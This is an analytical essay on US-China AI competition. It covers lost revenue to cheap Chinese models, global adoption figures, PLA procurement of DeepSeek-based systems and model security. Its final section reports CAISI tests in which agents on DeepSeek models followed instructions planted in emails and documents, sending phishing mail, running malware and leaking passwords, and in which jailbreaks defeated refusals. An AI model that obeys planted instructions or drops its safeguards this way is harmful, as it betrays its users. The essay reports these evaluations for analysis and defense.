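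Suppose that Chinese competition caused the whole reduction, and that Americans accounted for 60% of the spending by Anthropic's customers. American customers would have gained $360 million of what Anthropic lost, and foreign customers the other $240 million, so the direct cost to the United States would be $240 million in the quarter. To estimate the full cost, we would have to subtract the savings of Americans who moved to Chinese models, the profits from products built on those models, and the value to people who could not have afforded Claude. We would also have to add the sales that Anthropic lost to Chinese companies. Any of these amounts could easily be larger than $240 million.

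A proper estimate would need customers' records from before and after K3's release, showing what they bought, what they paid and what they would have used instead. Researchers could compare work that Kimi does well but cheap American models do badly with work that only frontier models can do. If American prices fell much more for the first kind of work, Chinese competition would be the likely reason. But if lower prices made investors unwilling to fund future models, the records would not show the largest loss, which would be the models that American developers never built.

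## Which country's models the rest of the world uses

When a company in Brazil or Indonesia chooses Kimi over Claude, the United States may lose more than the sale. Officials worry that countries that build on Chinese AI will also adopt Chinese standards, buy Chinese hardware and become easier for Beijing to influence. Fortune (2026) concluded in August that America was ahead in capability but losing in distribution. How much losing in distribution matters depends on what a country gains when foreigners use its models.

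### Using a technology and inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains power mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through its economy, even if another country invented them. These technologies have uses in almost every industry, but they raise productivity only after those industries reorganize, as he explains in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. Electric power made little difference to factories until they gave up the central steam engine with its shafts and belts. Such changes often take four or five decades. The country that makes them fastest outgrows its rivals and can then turn its wealth into military and political strength.

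One of Ding's cases is how the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914. Ding told The Wire China that the United States was then very far from the frontier of scientific research, and that Britain and Germany led in chemistry. But American manufacturers made better use of machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that any part would fit any copy of the product. They used this method to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Ding (2024) reports in *The Innovation Fallacy* that by 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. He credits technical schools and land-grant colleges, which trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, and common standards for parts such as screw threads. High wages and a huge home market also encouraged mechanization, so the case is consistent with his theory but doesn't prove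 it.

Applied to AI, the theory makes the American lead in frontier models less important, because a few months hardly count in a process that takes decades. It makes China's use of AI more important, since China could overtake the United States without ever building the best model. Ding considered this unlikely in 2024. By his figures, China ranked 83rd in the world for access to technologies such as cloud computing and industrial software, 67 places below the United States. It had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues instead that China may already be years ahead in putting AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding's figures predate the cheap Chinese models and measure readiness rather than use, while a list of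 places where China has installed AI does not show how much AI has raised their output.

The theory, however, is about the technology a country uses, not the technology it sells. In Ding's account, Japanese companies won much of the world market for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But Japanese businesses were slower to adopt computers, and the country's productivity stalled at about 90% of the American level. By the same reasoning, a Brazilian bank that runs on Qwen makes Brazil more productive, and an American startup that runs on Kimi helps the United States. To conclude that foreign users make China stronger, we need a further argument about how a supplier gains influence over its customers.

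### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (2026), by Nathan Lambert of Interconnects and his colleague Florian Brand, is the most thorough count of open-weight models. It covers about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. It also counts derivatives, which are models adapted from other models.

| Measure | China | United States | Europe |
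|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads up to March 2025 | 97 million | 177 million | 65 million |
| All downloads up to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 163 million |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | 4% |

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. In November 2023, they accounted for only 10% of new derivatives.

These figures count every request for a model's files as a download. A company whose testing software fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. This inflates the numbers for small models. Models with under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot,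 MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

China's lead in downloads comes mostly from Alibaba's Qwen models, which account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Meta's Llama accounts for 476 million of the American ones. Without those two families, the United States would lead by 247 million to 208 million. Lambert and Brand also compared each model with others of its size, dividing its downloads by those of the tenth most popular model at the same age. Six months after its release, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached it. American open models can still attract users when they are good, at least in the middle sizes.

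Derivatives are better evidence of real use, because someone has done some work on the model. Lambert and Brand found them through a tag that names the parent model, and left out those with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackage the parent. Their count misses models that people don't upload, such as a version of Qwen that a bank adapts for its own staff and keeps private.

### Do Chinese models carry most of the world's AI work?

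Claims that Chinese models lead in global use are based mostly on data from OpenRouter, an American marketplace that lets developers reach many companies' models through one API. In December 2025, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) presented OpenRouter's figures as shares of total global use. By February, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) was reporting that Chinese models had passed American ones in "global token usage", and in September the China Daily headline *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) made a similar claim. Chu (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that "AI models worldwide" had processed 172 trillion tokens in a week of October, of which Chinese models handled 86.74 trillion, but the 172 trillion was only OpenRouter's total.

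Some Chinese media avoid the mistake. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) warns that OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own servers and consumer apps. But its comparison by country covers only the nine most popular models. In the week ending November 22, the six Chinese models in that group processed 111 trillion tokens and the three American ones 19 trillion. Models outside the top nine processed another 80 trillion.

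Chinese open-weight models recently handled about two-thirds of all tokens on OpenRouter, based on two reports. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of the platform's tokens in the week of November 23. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), seven Chinese developers had recently accounted for 87% of open-weight tokens.

But OpenRouter is a small part of the market. It handled 250 trillion tokens that week, and paying customers spent an average of $0.14 per million. Even if customers had paid that rate for every token, the week's total would have been about $35 million, compared with the roughly $1.3 billion a week that Anthropic took in during the third quarter. Epoch AI calls OpenRouter's rankings misleading because most Claude users probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Developers on OpenRouter can also compare prices and switch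 models easily, so we expect them to choose cheap models more often than a large company with a contract would.

Token counts also overstate the importance of cheap, repetitive work. In October the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, much of it cheap cached text, compared with about 3,500 tokens for a request from a person. One inexpensive DeepSeek model processed nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens in the week ending November 22. Closed models still received almost three-quarters of the money, so Chinese open models received at most about $9 million a week.

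The change in spending is more impressive than the token count. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together took 34% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on coding models in the week of November 9, compared with about 4% in early December 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026). Customers were choosing Chinese models for work they valued enough to pay for. But the figures cover only OpenRouter's customers, so they don't show which models do most of the world's AI work. A full count would also include the apps and APIs that people use inside China, which might change the global result without making any other country more dependent on Chinese models.

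### Use by country and paid use

The best data by country come from *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND. It estimates visits to the websites of the main American and Chinese chatbots from 135 countries. In the two months after DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese share rose from 3% to 13%. The share exceeded 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11, mostly developing countries and countries with close ties to China. In August 2025, however, American sites received about 93% of all visits, so the Chinese share had fallen to about 7% at most.

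Price probably explains little of this pattern. Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as their American rivals, but most visitors to chatbot sites use free versions. Wang and Siler-Evans also doubt that diplomacy affects ordinary users' choices much, although China signs AI agreements with more countries than the United States does. Their data are more than a year old and exclude people who use a Chinese model inside another company's product, which is how the public usually uses open-weight models.

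The most detailed source on paid use covers only American companies. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 business decision-makers in September 2026. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), Menlo put companies' AI spending in 2026 at $177 billion, including $122.7 billion for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese models accounted for 89% of spending on open models. But Menlo estimated that open models process about 2,900 trillion tokens a month at an average of $0.13 per million, which comes to about $4.5 billion a year.

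The survey also shows that downloads are a poor predictor of paid use. Kimi received 61% of American companies' spending on open models. Qwen received only 3%, although it had accounted for four-fifths of all Chinese downloads in March.

The headline in 观察者网, which translates as "American companies' open-model bill, 89% paid to Chinese AI", is also wrong about who gets paid. Customers who use an American host, as Cursor did with Fireworks, pay that host and not necessarily the Chinese developer. Yicai Global notes that Chinese developers have had trouble turning their lead in traffic into income.

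### From adoption to influence

President Trump's AI Action Plan predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", as quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. Analysts at JPMorganChase similarly expect the country that provides the infrastructure to gain geopolitical leverage and influence over standards. Both arguments are about more than models. China gains very different amounts of power depending on how a Chinese model reaches foreign customers.

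| How the customer runs the model | Who gets paid | What the Chinese side could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on an American cloud | American cloud and chip companies | New versions |
| The Chinese developer's API | The Chinese developer | All access, immediately |
| Downloaded weights on a Chinese cloud | The Chinese cloud company | The computing service and new versions |
| Downloaded weights on Huawei chips in the customer's own data center | Huawei | More chips, repairs, software updates and new versions |

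#### Technical standards

Masoud (2026), a student fellow at Georgetown's law school, argues in *Diffuse and Democratize* that widely used systems spread regulatory assumptions and data governance habits. Masoud's main example is the "Beijing Effect", a term the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz use for the way Chinese approaches to data spread through Chinese-built digital infrastructure. Governments often want this infrastructure because it helps them keep data within their borders and under state control.

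A downloaded model doesn't determine where data is stored or who can inspect it, so this worry is more reasonable for telecom networks and government clouds, which do. The model just takes in text and returns text. Chinese developers have so far adopted an American standard to make switching easy. DeepSeek's own API, for example, accepts requests in the format that OpenAI devised. Chinese developers could later add features that work only with their own software, but customers who have the weights could keep using the old version.

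#### Hosting and hardware

Open Chinese models can increase American companies' sales. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. A customer who runs an open Chinese model such as Kimi on their servers pays them and, indirectly, Nvidia.

Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, thinks this could change. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he says DeepSeek optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips and did not train it on Nvidia hardware. Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from under 10% before the 2022 American export controls to nearly 50% three years later. Chen asks what would happen if DeepSeek and Huawei built a complete system together and sold it to poorer countries. Those countries would then depend on China, but mostly for the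 chips. A model that runs well on Ascend can also run on Nvidia's chips, and if a free model works on both, nobody has a reason to buy Huawei's chips unless they are cheaper or Nvidia's are unavailable.

#### Developer habits

Developers adjust their prompts and tools to the model they use, so switching takes work. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* describes removing a Chinese model as an engineering project rather than a change of policy. But the history of open models suggests that developers switch quickly. Meta's models had 37% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter in January 2025, and by August they had dropped out of the top ten. DeepSeek's share fell from 76% in June 2025 to 31% the following January, mostly because other Chinese model developers gained share.

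Developers who adapt models have switched almost as readily. Mistral, a French company, had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama reached 44% in August 2024 and has since fallen to 11%. Qwen now has 69%, but both of its predecessors lost their lead within about a year of their peak. Companies with large, tested products probably switch more slowly than the people who upload derivatives. Still, habit did not stop developers from leaving Meta's models for better Chinese ones, and it may not stop them from leaving Alibaba's for better American ones.

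#### Political leverage

A supplier has leverage if it can withhold something the customer needs. Beijing therefore has little leverage over customers who have downloaded a Chinese model's weights and could replace later versions with slightly weaker American models. It would have much more over a government that used a Chinese API for public services or had filled its data centers with Huawei chips.

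Customers of American suppliers face the same risk, as June's suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. A government that wants to avoid that risk has a good reason to prefer weights it can keep, whichever country they come from.

China might also gain goodwill, or influence over what people read. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) argues that American companies should license their models permissively to counter the influence Beijing hopes for. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that political censorship in Chinese models' answers has not put off foreign users. But goodwill is hard to convert into concessions, and many people who use a product built on Qwen will never know that the model is Chinese.

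### Exporting an American package

If chips and cloud services create more lasting ties than models do, the United States has a reason to sell them abroad while its products are still better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) makes this case, predicting that Chinese companies will eventually produce enough AI chips to build data centers around the world, then use the revenue and data to overtake American developers. The paper recommends that the US government promote American chips, data centers, models and applications as a package before this happens, with financing and support in standards negotiations. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program to promote exports of such packages.

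Masoud adds that private companies will not build enough in poor countries, where borrowing is expensive and profits are thin. The US International Development Finance Corporation, which had about $43 billion in loans and other commitments in the 2025 fiscal year, could pay for data centers, reliable power and training there. The proposal addresses a real obstacle, because about 30 countries have most of the world's advanced AI computing power, and free weights are of little use to a hospital without servers.

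But the package doesn't have to include an American closed model. A customer in Kenya who runs Kimi in an American-built data center depends on the United States for computing power and on China only for updates. Insisting on Claude or GPT would earn American developers more per customer, but it might lead a cost-conscious government to take Huawei's offer instead. American open models such as Amazon's Ergo would avoid this problem if they were good enough.

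### Cheap models for poorer countries

At Menlo's average prices, a health service in a poor country that needed to process a trillion tokens a year would pay $700,000 for closed models or $130,000 for open ones. If it could spend only $200,000, it would buy an open model, and no American developer would lose a sale. Its patients would benefit, and so would an American company if the service rented American servers. The United States would lose up to $700,000 in sales only if the service would otherwise have bought a closed model.

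Chinese competition abroad therefore hurts the United States mostly by taking sales to customers who can afford American prices, in places such as Europe, Japan and the Gulf. In poorer countries, the United States could mainly lose influence, and downloaded weights threaten that much less than Chinese data centers do. Even someone who cares only about how the United States fares relative to China has little reason to object when a Chinese model improves a hospital in Kenya, unless China also gains from it. A country that becomes richer by using Chinese models may also buy more American products later.

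This argument is weaker if free Chinese models lead their users to buy Chinese infrastructure later. A government that starts with Qwen may hire Alibaba's cloud company to run it, then buy the company's other services because they work well together. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, makes the broader argument that open AI reinforces China's industrial dominance. Download counts can't show whether free models are leading to such sales abroad, because they don't record where a model runs.

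### How to recognize lasting dependence

The release of an American open model as good and as cheap as the best Chinese one would be a good test of whether foreign customers are free to switch. If they are, Chinese models' share of new projects should fall within months, as Meta's did in 2025. If most customers were still starting new projects on Chinese models a year later, something other than quality and price would be keeping them there. Ergo is still too far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro to provide this test, though it already has some users on OpenRouter.

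If Moonshot doubled its price, or Beijing delayed the release of a new model's weights, researchers could also record how many customers left, how long switching took and what it cost them. They would need to separate customers who run their own copies from those who use Chinese APIs, clouds or chips, since the latter should find it harder to leave.

The most useful figure would be the share of each country's AI computing that runs on Chinese-operated servers or Chinese chips. Governments could collect it from data-center operators and publish it alongside any rules or contracts that only Chinese products can satisfy. If that share stayed low while Qwen's downloads kept rising, China would be supplying the world software that it could not take back. If the share rose, especially in the countries where DeepSeek's website first became popular, the comparison with Huawei's telecom equipment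 would start to fit.

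## Use by the Chinese military and intelligence services

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can download the same free models as anyone else. Just Security quotes US officials who believe that DeepSeek "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to Chinese military and intelligence operations. In December 2025, some members of Congress asked the Pentagon to designate DeepSeek a Chinese military company. How much such models add to Chinese power depends on how many end up in working systems and what the PLA would otherwise have used.

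### From a public model to a military system

After a company such as DeepSeek releases a model, a contractor or military laboratory adapts it, perhaps by training it further on military documents or connecting it to radar data. A PLA unit then invites bids, chooses a supplier and tests the result before soldiers or analysts start to rely on it. The Chinese government tries to shorten this process through military-civil fusion, a policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defense work.

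Because DeepSeek's model has open weights, a contractor can build on it without telling the company. A military tender that names the model therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek helped, though US officials may know more from other sources. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about military use, according to Taipei Times (2025). A diagram from the Special Competitive Studies Project shows a path from disguised access to an American model, through a Chinese model trained on its outputs, to state systems. The organization says the diagram illustrates a mechanism and does not trace the path of every model.

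### Who sells AI to the PLA

The largest public study of the purchasing step is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices announcing the winners of AI-related PLA contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract, then looked up the 338 that had won two or more.

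Of these 338 suppliers, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. One of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech translation system. But the 243 companies' contracts were worth about $170,000 on average, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies, and most of the biggest suppliers were traditional defense conglomerates and military-linked universities.

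The study, often cited as evidence that commercial AI flows to the Chinese military, shows that civilian companies sell to the PLA but doesn't trace any model from a commercial laboratory into a military system. Its definition of "AI-related" includes drones, virtual reality and data collection. The notices that state a price total $535.5 million and average about $256,000 each, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. McFaul and colleagues warn that classified purchases are missing and that the public ones may not be representative. The data end a month before DeepSeek released R1, so they don't cover the PLA's use of it or any later model. CSET had already found in 2021 that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were private companies founded after 2010.

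### Papers, requests and systems in use

Requests for bids are better evidence about language models because some name the model. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes several from 2025. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. Another request was for DeepSeek software to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack". The PLA's psychological warfare unit for Taiwan, Unit 61716, has also worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

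*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents, all from a six-month period, that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Taipei Times reported that Reuters saw a dozen such tenders in 2025, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). In one experiment, members of a PLA unit used GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarized computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 did (Cheung, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, 2026). Such papers usually appear a year or two after the work, so they may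 understate what the PLA can do now. However, they describe early research and don't show that anyone has bought the resulting systems.

The evidence also varies by company. SCSP describes state use and research involving DeepSeek and Qwen as documented, but finds only indirect ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. The US government put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernization. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China includes an annex on Z.ai and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 caused the most alarm in Washington in 2026, is among the companies with the weakest documented military links. K3 came out only in July, however, so tenders naming it may not have had time to appear.

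There is very little public evidence of systems in regular use. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, many allowed only three to six months for delivery, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers think many were trials, and they could not tell whether any led to a working product. The uses Cheung and Lau could describe are more ordinary. A senior designer of Chinese fighter jets said his team used DeepSeek in its research, and police officers used it mostly to draft documents. More advanced systems may exist in secret, especially in the intelligence services.

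Chinese military researchers disagree about DeepSeek. Some praise it for running on Huawei's chips and needing little computing power. Experts at an artillery academy objected that R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others complained of unstable response times and tests too small to be reliable. Some of the praise is also poorly supported. One paper puts DeepSeek at an eighth of GPT-4's size, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

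### Would the PLA have had a usable model anyway?

Even without Chinese copies of American models, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would almost certainly have had a capable model to use, because American companies also give models away. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence, concluded that the PLA had very likely used models from Meta, OpenAI and the international BigScience project as well as Chinese ones. A license that forbids military use does little to stop a foreign army from using a model it has already downloaded.

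In one case, the PLA may have sought to use an American model modified by a Chinese company. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 advanced Nvidia chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B in research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. The DeepSeek model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. If the laboratory meant that model, it was depending on Meta's decision to release Llama's weights as well as on DeepSeek's work.

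In late 2026 the best Chinese open model was only about three months ahead of the best American one. Chinese models have other advantages for the PLA. They run well on Huawei's chips, and Chinese companies can adapt them for secret projects. Many PLA requests also require domestic technology. Most of these advantages come from having a domestic AI industry, which China would have even if its companies had never copied Claude.

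McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial progress still matters because China's best models come from companies such as DeepSeek rather than from state laboratories, so slowing the companies would also slow the PLA. This argument is sound, but it implies that distillation helps the PLA no more than it helps the companies progress. Cheung considers distillation important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". The papers also show that military researchers can query American models themselves, so stopping the companies would not entirely cut off the PLA's access.

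### Which tasks need a frontier model

For much military work, having any competent model matters far more than having the latest one. Suppose an intelligence unit intercepts 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are important, and its analysts can read 2,000. If they choose messages at random, they will find about two of the important ones. If they use an old model to choose the 2,000, they might find 90. With a frontier model, they might find 95.

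Small errors matter more when a model has to complete many steps without help. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Replication therefore helps the PLA most with tasks that require a model to work independently for long periods. The table applies this reasoning to tasks in the PLA's requests.

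| Task | Benefit from a better general model | What else the PLA needs |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarizing documents | Small, because older models already do this well | The documents |
| Finding submarines with sonar | Very small, because this needs specialized software | Recordings of real submarines |
| Coordinating drones | Moderate, mostly in turning orders into plans | Models small enough to carry, and radio links that survive jamming |
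| Advising commanders | Possibly large, but hard to test in peacetime | Realistic exercises and officers who can spot bad advice |
| Breaking into computer networks | Large, because attacks involve many dependent steps | Access to the target and people to direct the operation |

Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied concern sensing, such as tracking objects at sea or combining data from different sensors. Such systems could threaten American ships and submarines, but a copy of Claude's writing and coding abilities would do little to make them work. The military papers also don't always aim for the largest models. Cheung told Reuters that the researchers want to transfer Western models' reasoning into "smaller systems they can control and deploy locally", according to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*.

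### Why weapons are hard to copy and models are not

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that copying the leading power's weapons no longer saves a rising power much time or money, because weapons have become so complex. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighter jets despite modern communications and cyber-espionage.

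A modern weapon and each of its parts have to work almost perfectly. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gilli brothers give the example of an engine with a 0.1% chance of failure, which would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Engineers learn to avoid such failures through years of expensive trial and error. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can do it but can't fully explain it in a manual. In War on the Rocks, the brothers quote former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

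A language model's knowledge is recorded in its weights. Moonshot's engineers may have needed much tacit knowledge to train Kimi K3, but a contractor who downloads it gets a perfect copy without learning any of that. Distillation doesn't even require the original file. Someone who steals a jet engine, by contrast, doesn't learn from it how to make another. Tacit knowledge still helps a developer train the next frontier model, but Chinese companies have evidently acquired a lot of it. The barrier the Gillis describe therefore gives little protection to the model itself. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) made the related criticism that their case was strong for very advanced systems that draw on many industries, but less clear for other military technology.

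Their argument does apply to the system around the model. The PLA can't download recordings of American submarines, so it has to make its own, and its procurement requests include projects to collect ocean data and computers to store it. Sensors and weapons use different data formats, and drones have to stay in contact while an enemy jams their radios. Officers also have to learn when to overrule the software. This may be especially hard in the PLA. According to Probasco and colleagues, it wants such systems partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgment, so it could easily rely on them too much. Many requests also exclude companies less than three years old, which keeps out some of the newest ideas.

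American forces face most of the same difficulties. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* observes that the Pentagon has historically failed at adopting technology, not at inventing it. Probasco and colleagues warn that a lead in AI models does not guarantee that the American military will use AI better than the PLA.

A military that adopts new models slowly can lose more time than its country's developers gained. Suppose Chinese companies match an American model four months after its release, but would need seven without distillation, and the PLA takes another six months to put a model into service. The PLA then has an equivalent model in service ten months after the American release, instead of 13 without distillation. If American forces adopt new models within a month, as the Pentagon's 2026 strategy intends, distillation cuts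 their lead over the PLA from 12 months to nine. If they take a year, distillation moves them from one month ahead of the PLA to two months behind. Distillation sets the United States back three months in both cases, while adopting models in a month instead of a year would gain it 11.

### Evidence of a shift in the military balance

More tenders that mention DeepSeek would show continued interest, but not greater military power. Repeat orders would be stronger evidence, especially if several units bought the same system after a trial and kept it updated. The requests and contract awards that CSET collected cover the same two years, so researchers could try to match them and then look for later orders. They would need to save new documents quickly, because the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends that the Pentagon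 track how long a system takes to enter use, how often it can be updated and how many parts of the military adopt it. Analysts could estimate the same things for the PLA.

Military exercises would be even better evidence. If Chinese forces began to find ships and direct missiles at them much faster, and could do so while being jammed, American commanders would have reason to worry regardless of which AI model the software used. US intelligence agencies are more likely than outside researchers to have this evidence, but they could publish general findings without revealing how they got them.

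To find out whether replication was responsible, American researchers could build prototypes of the systems in the PLA's requests and run each with a recent Chinese model, an American open-weight model, and an older Chinese model that represents slower progress. If a translation tool or drone planner worked equally well with all three, copying frontier models would have added little to it. If only the recent Chinese model could complete a long cyber operation, the months its developer saved by copying would matter a great deal.

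## Security flaws, censorship and misuse of released models

Anyone can download a released model, including the Chinese army. An American company that chooses to install Qwen may find that a stranger's email can take control of the model, but the company can take precautions or switch to another one. A criminal may also use Qwen to break into a company that has never used Chinese AI and had no choice in the matter.

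### Hijacked agents and jailbreaks

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the emails, web pages or documents it reads, so that it follows those instructions instead of its user's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's 2025 tests of such attacks on simulated systems. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, the May 2025 version of R1, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over their users' passwords.

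A twelvefold difference in how often models follow planted instructions matters a lot for an agent that reads many messages. Suppose an American model followed one planted instruction in 100 and DeepSeek's followed 12. After ten messages containing such instructions, the chance of having followed at least one would be about 10% for the American model and 72% for DeepSeek's.

CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. With one common jailbreak, R1 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This weakness matters most to companies that offer the model to the public, because their customers could misuse it. Criminals with their own copy have less need of a jailbreak, since they can remove the safeguards altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was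 "dangerous and shortsighted".

The results for GLM-5.2, which CAISI published in July 2026, were much better. For each scenario, CAISI planted the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in an email, calendar event or document, and GLM-5.2 never followed the planted instructions. Z.ai could have trained the model to resist known attacks, so CAISI also used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones, though this test covered only one attack task. DeepSeek and Z.ai are different companies, so the two evaluations don't show a trend, but open Chinese models evidently aren't all easy to hijack.

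GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) without stating a malicious purpose. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found no refusals in its own hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

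### What changes when users run the model themselves

Many American companies keep their data away from China by running Chinese models on their own machines or renting them from an American host. China's National Intelligence Law can oblige Chinese developers to assist the state's intelligence work, as Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, but a developer can't hand over prompts it never receives. Just Security, which argues for restricting Chinese models, concedes that users can inspect and retrain open weights and run them entirely on American hardware.

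| Problem | Through the Chinese developer's app or API | On the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees prompts and files | Yes | No |
| The developer changes the model without notice | Possible | No |
| Attackers hijack an agent | Possible | Possible, but the user can restrict what the agent may do |
| Answers are slanted | Yes, on some subjects | Yes, though further training can reduce it |
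| The model writes insecure code | Possible | Possible |
| The model has a hidden backdoor | Possible | Possible |

Self-hosting therefore solves the problem that worries most buyers but leaves several others. Kaplan (2026) objects in *The Mole in the Model* that companies treat the network as the threat when the agent is "the thing holding the tools". An agent with permission to read a company's files and run commands could do damage even from a server in the United States. This argument applies to any model its user doesn't fully trust. The usual answer is to limit permissions, since a model that only summarizes public documents can do little harm.

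### Slanted answers

In its 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, but as heavily censored in Chinese as the May version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

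American models have a milder version of the same problem. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's position when researchers questioned them in Chinese than in English. This is probably because much of the Chinese text available for training comes from state-controlled media. Replacing Kimi with Claude would therefore reduce the slant for Chinese speakers but not eliminate it.

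The censorship also doesn't always survive when developers build on a Chinese model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes asking a DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The model claimed there was no evidence the camps existed, but a model distilled from it answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Slanted answers are therefore a serious drawback in a school tutor or news app that uses the original model, but a minor one in a product that a developer has retrained and checked, or that only writes code.

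### Backdoors and insecure code

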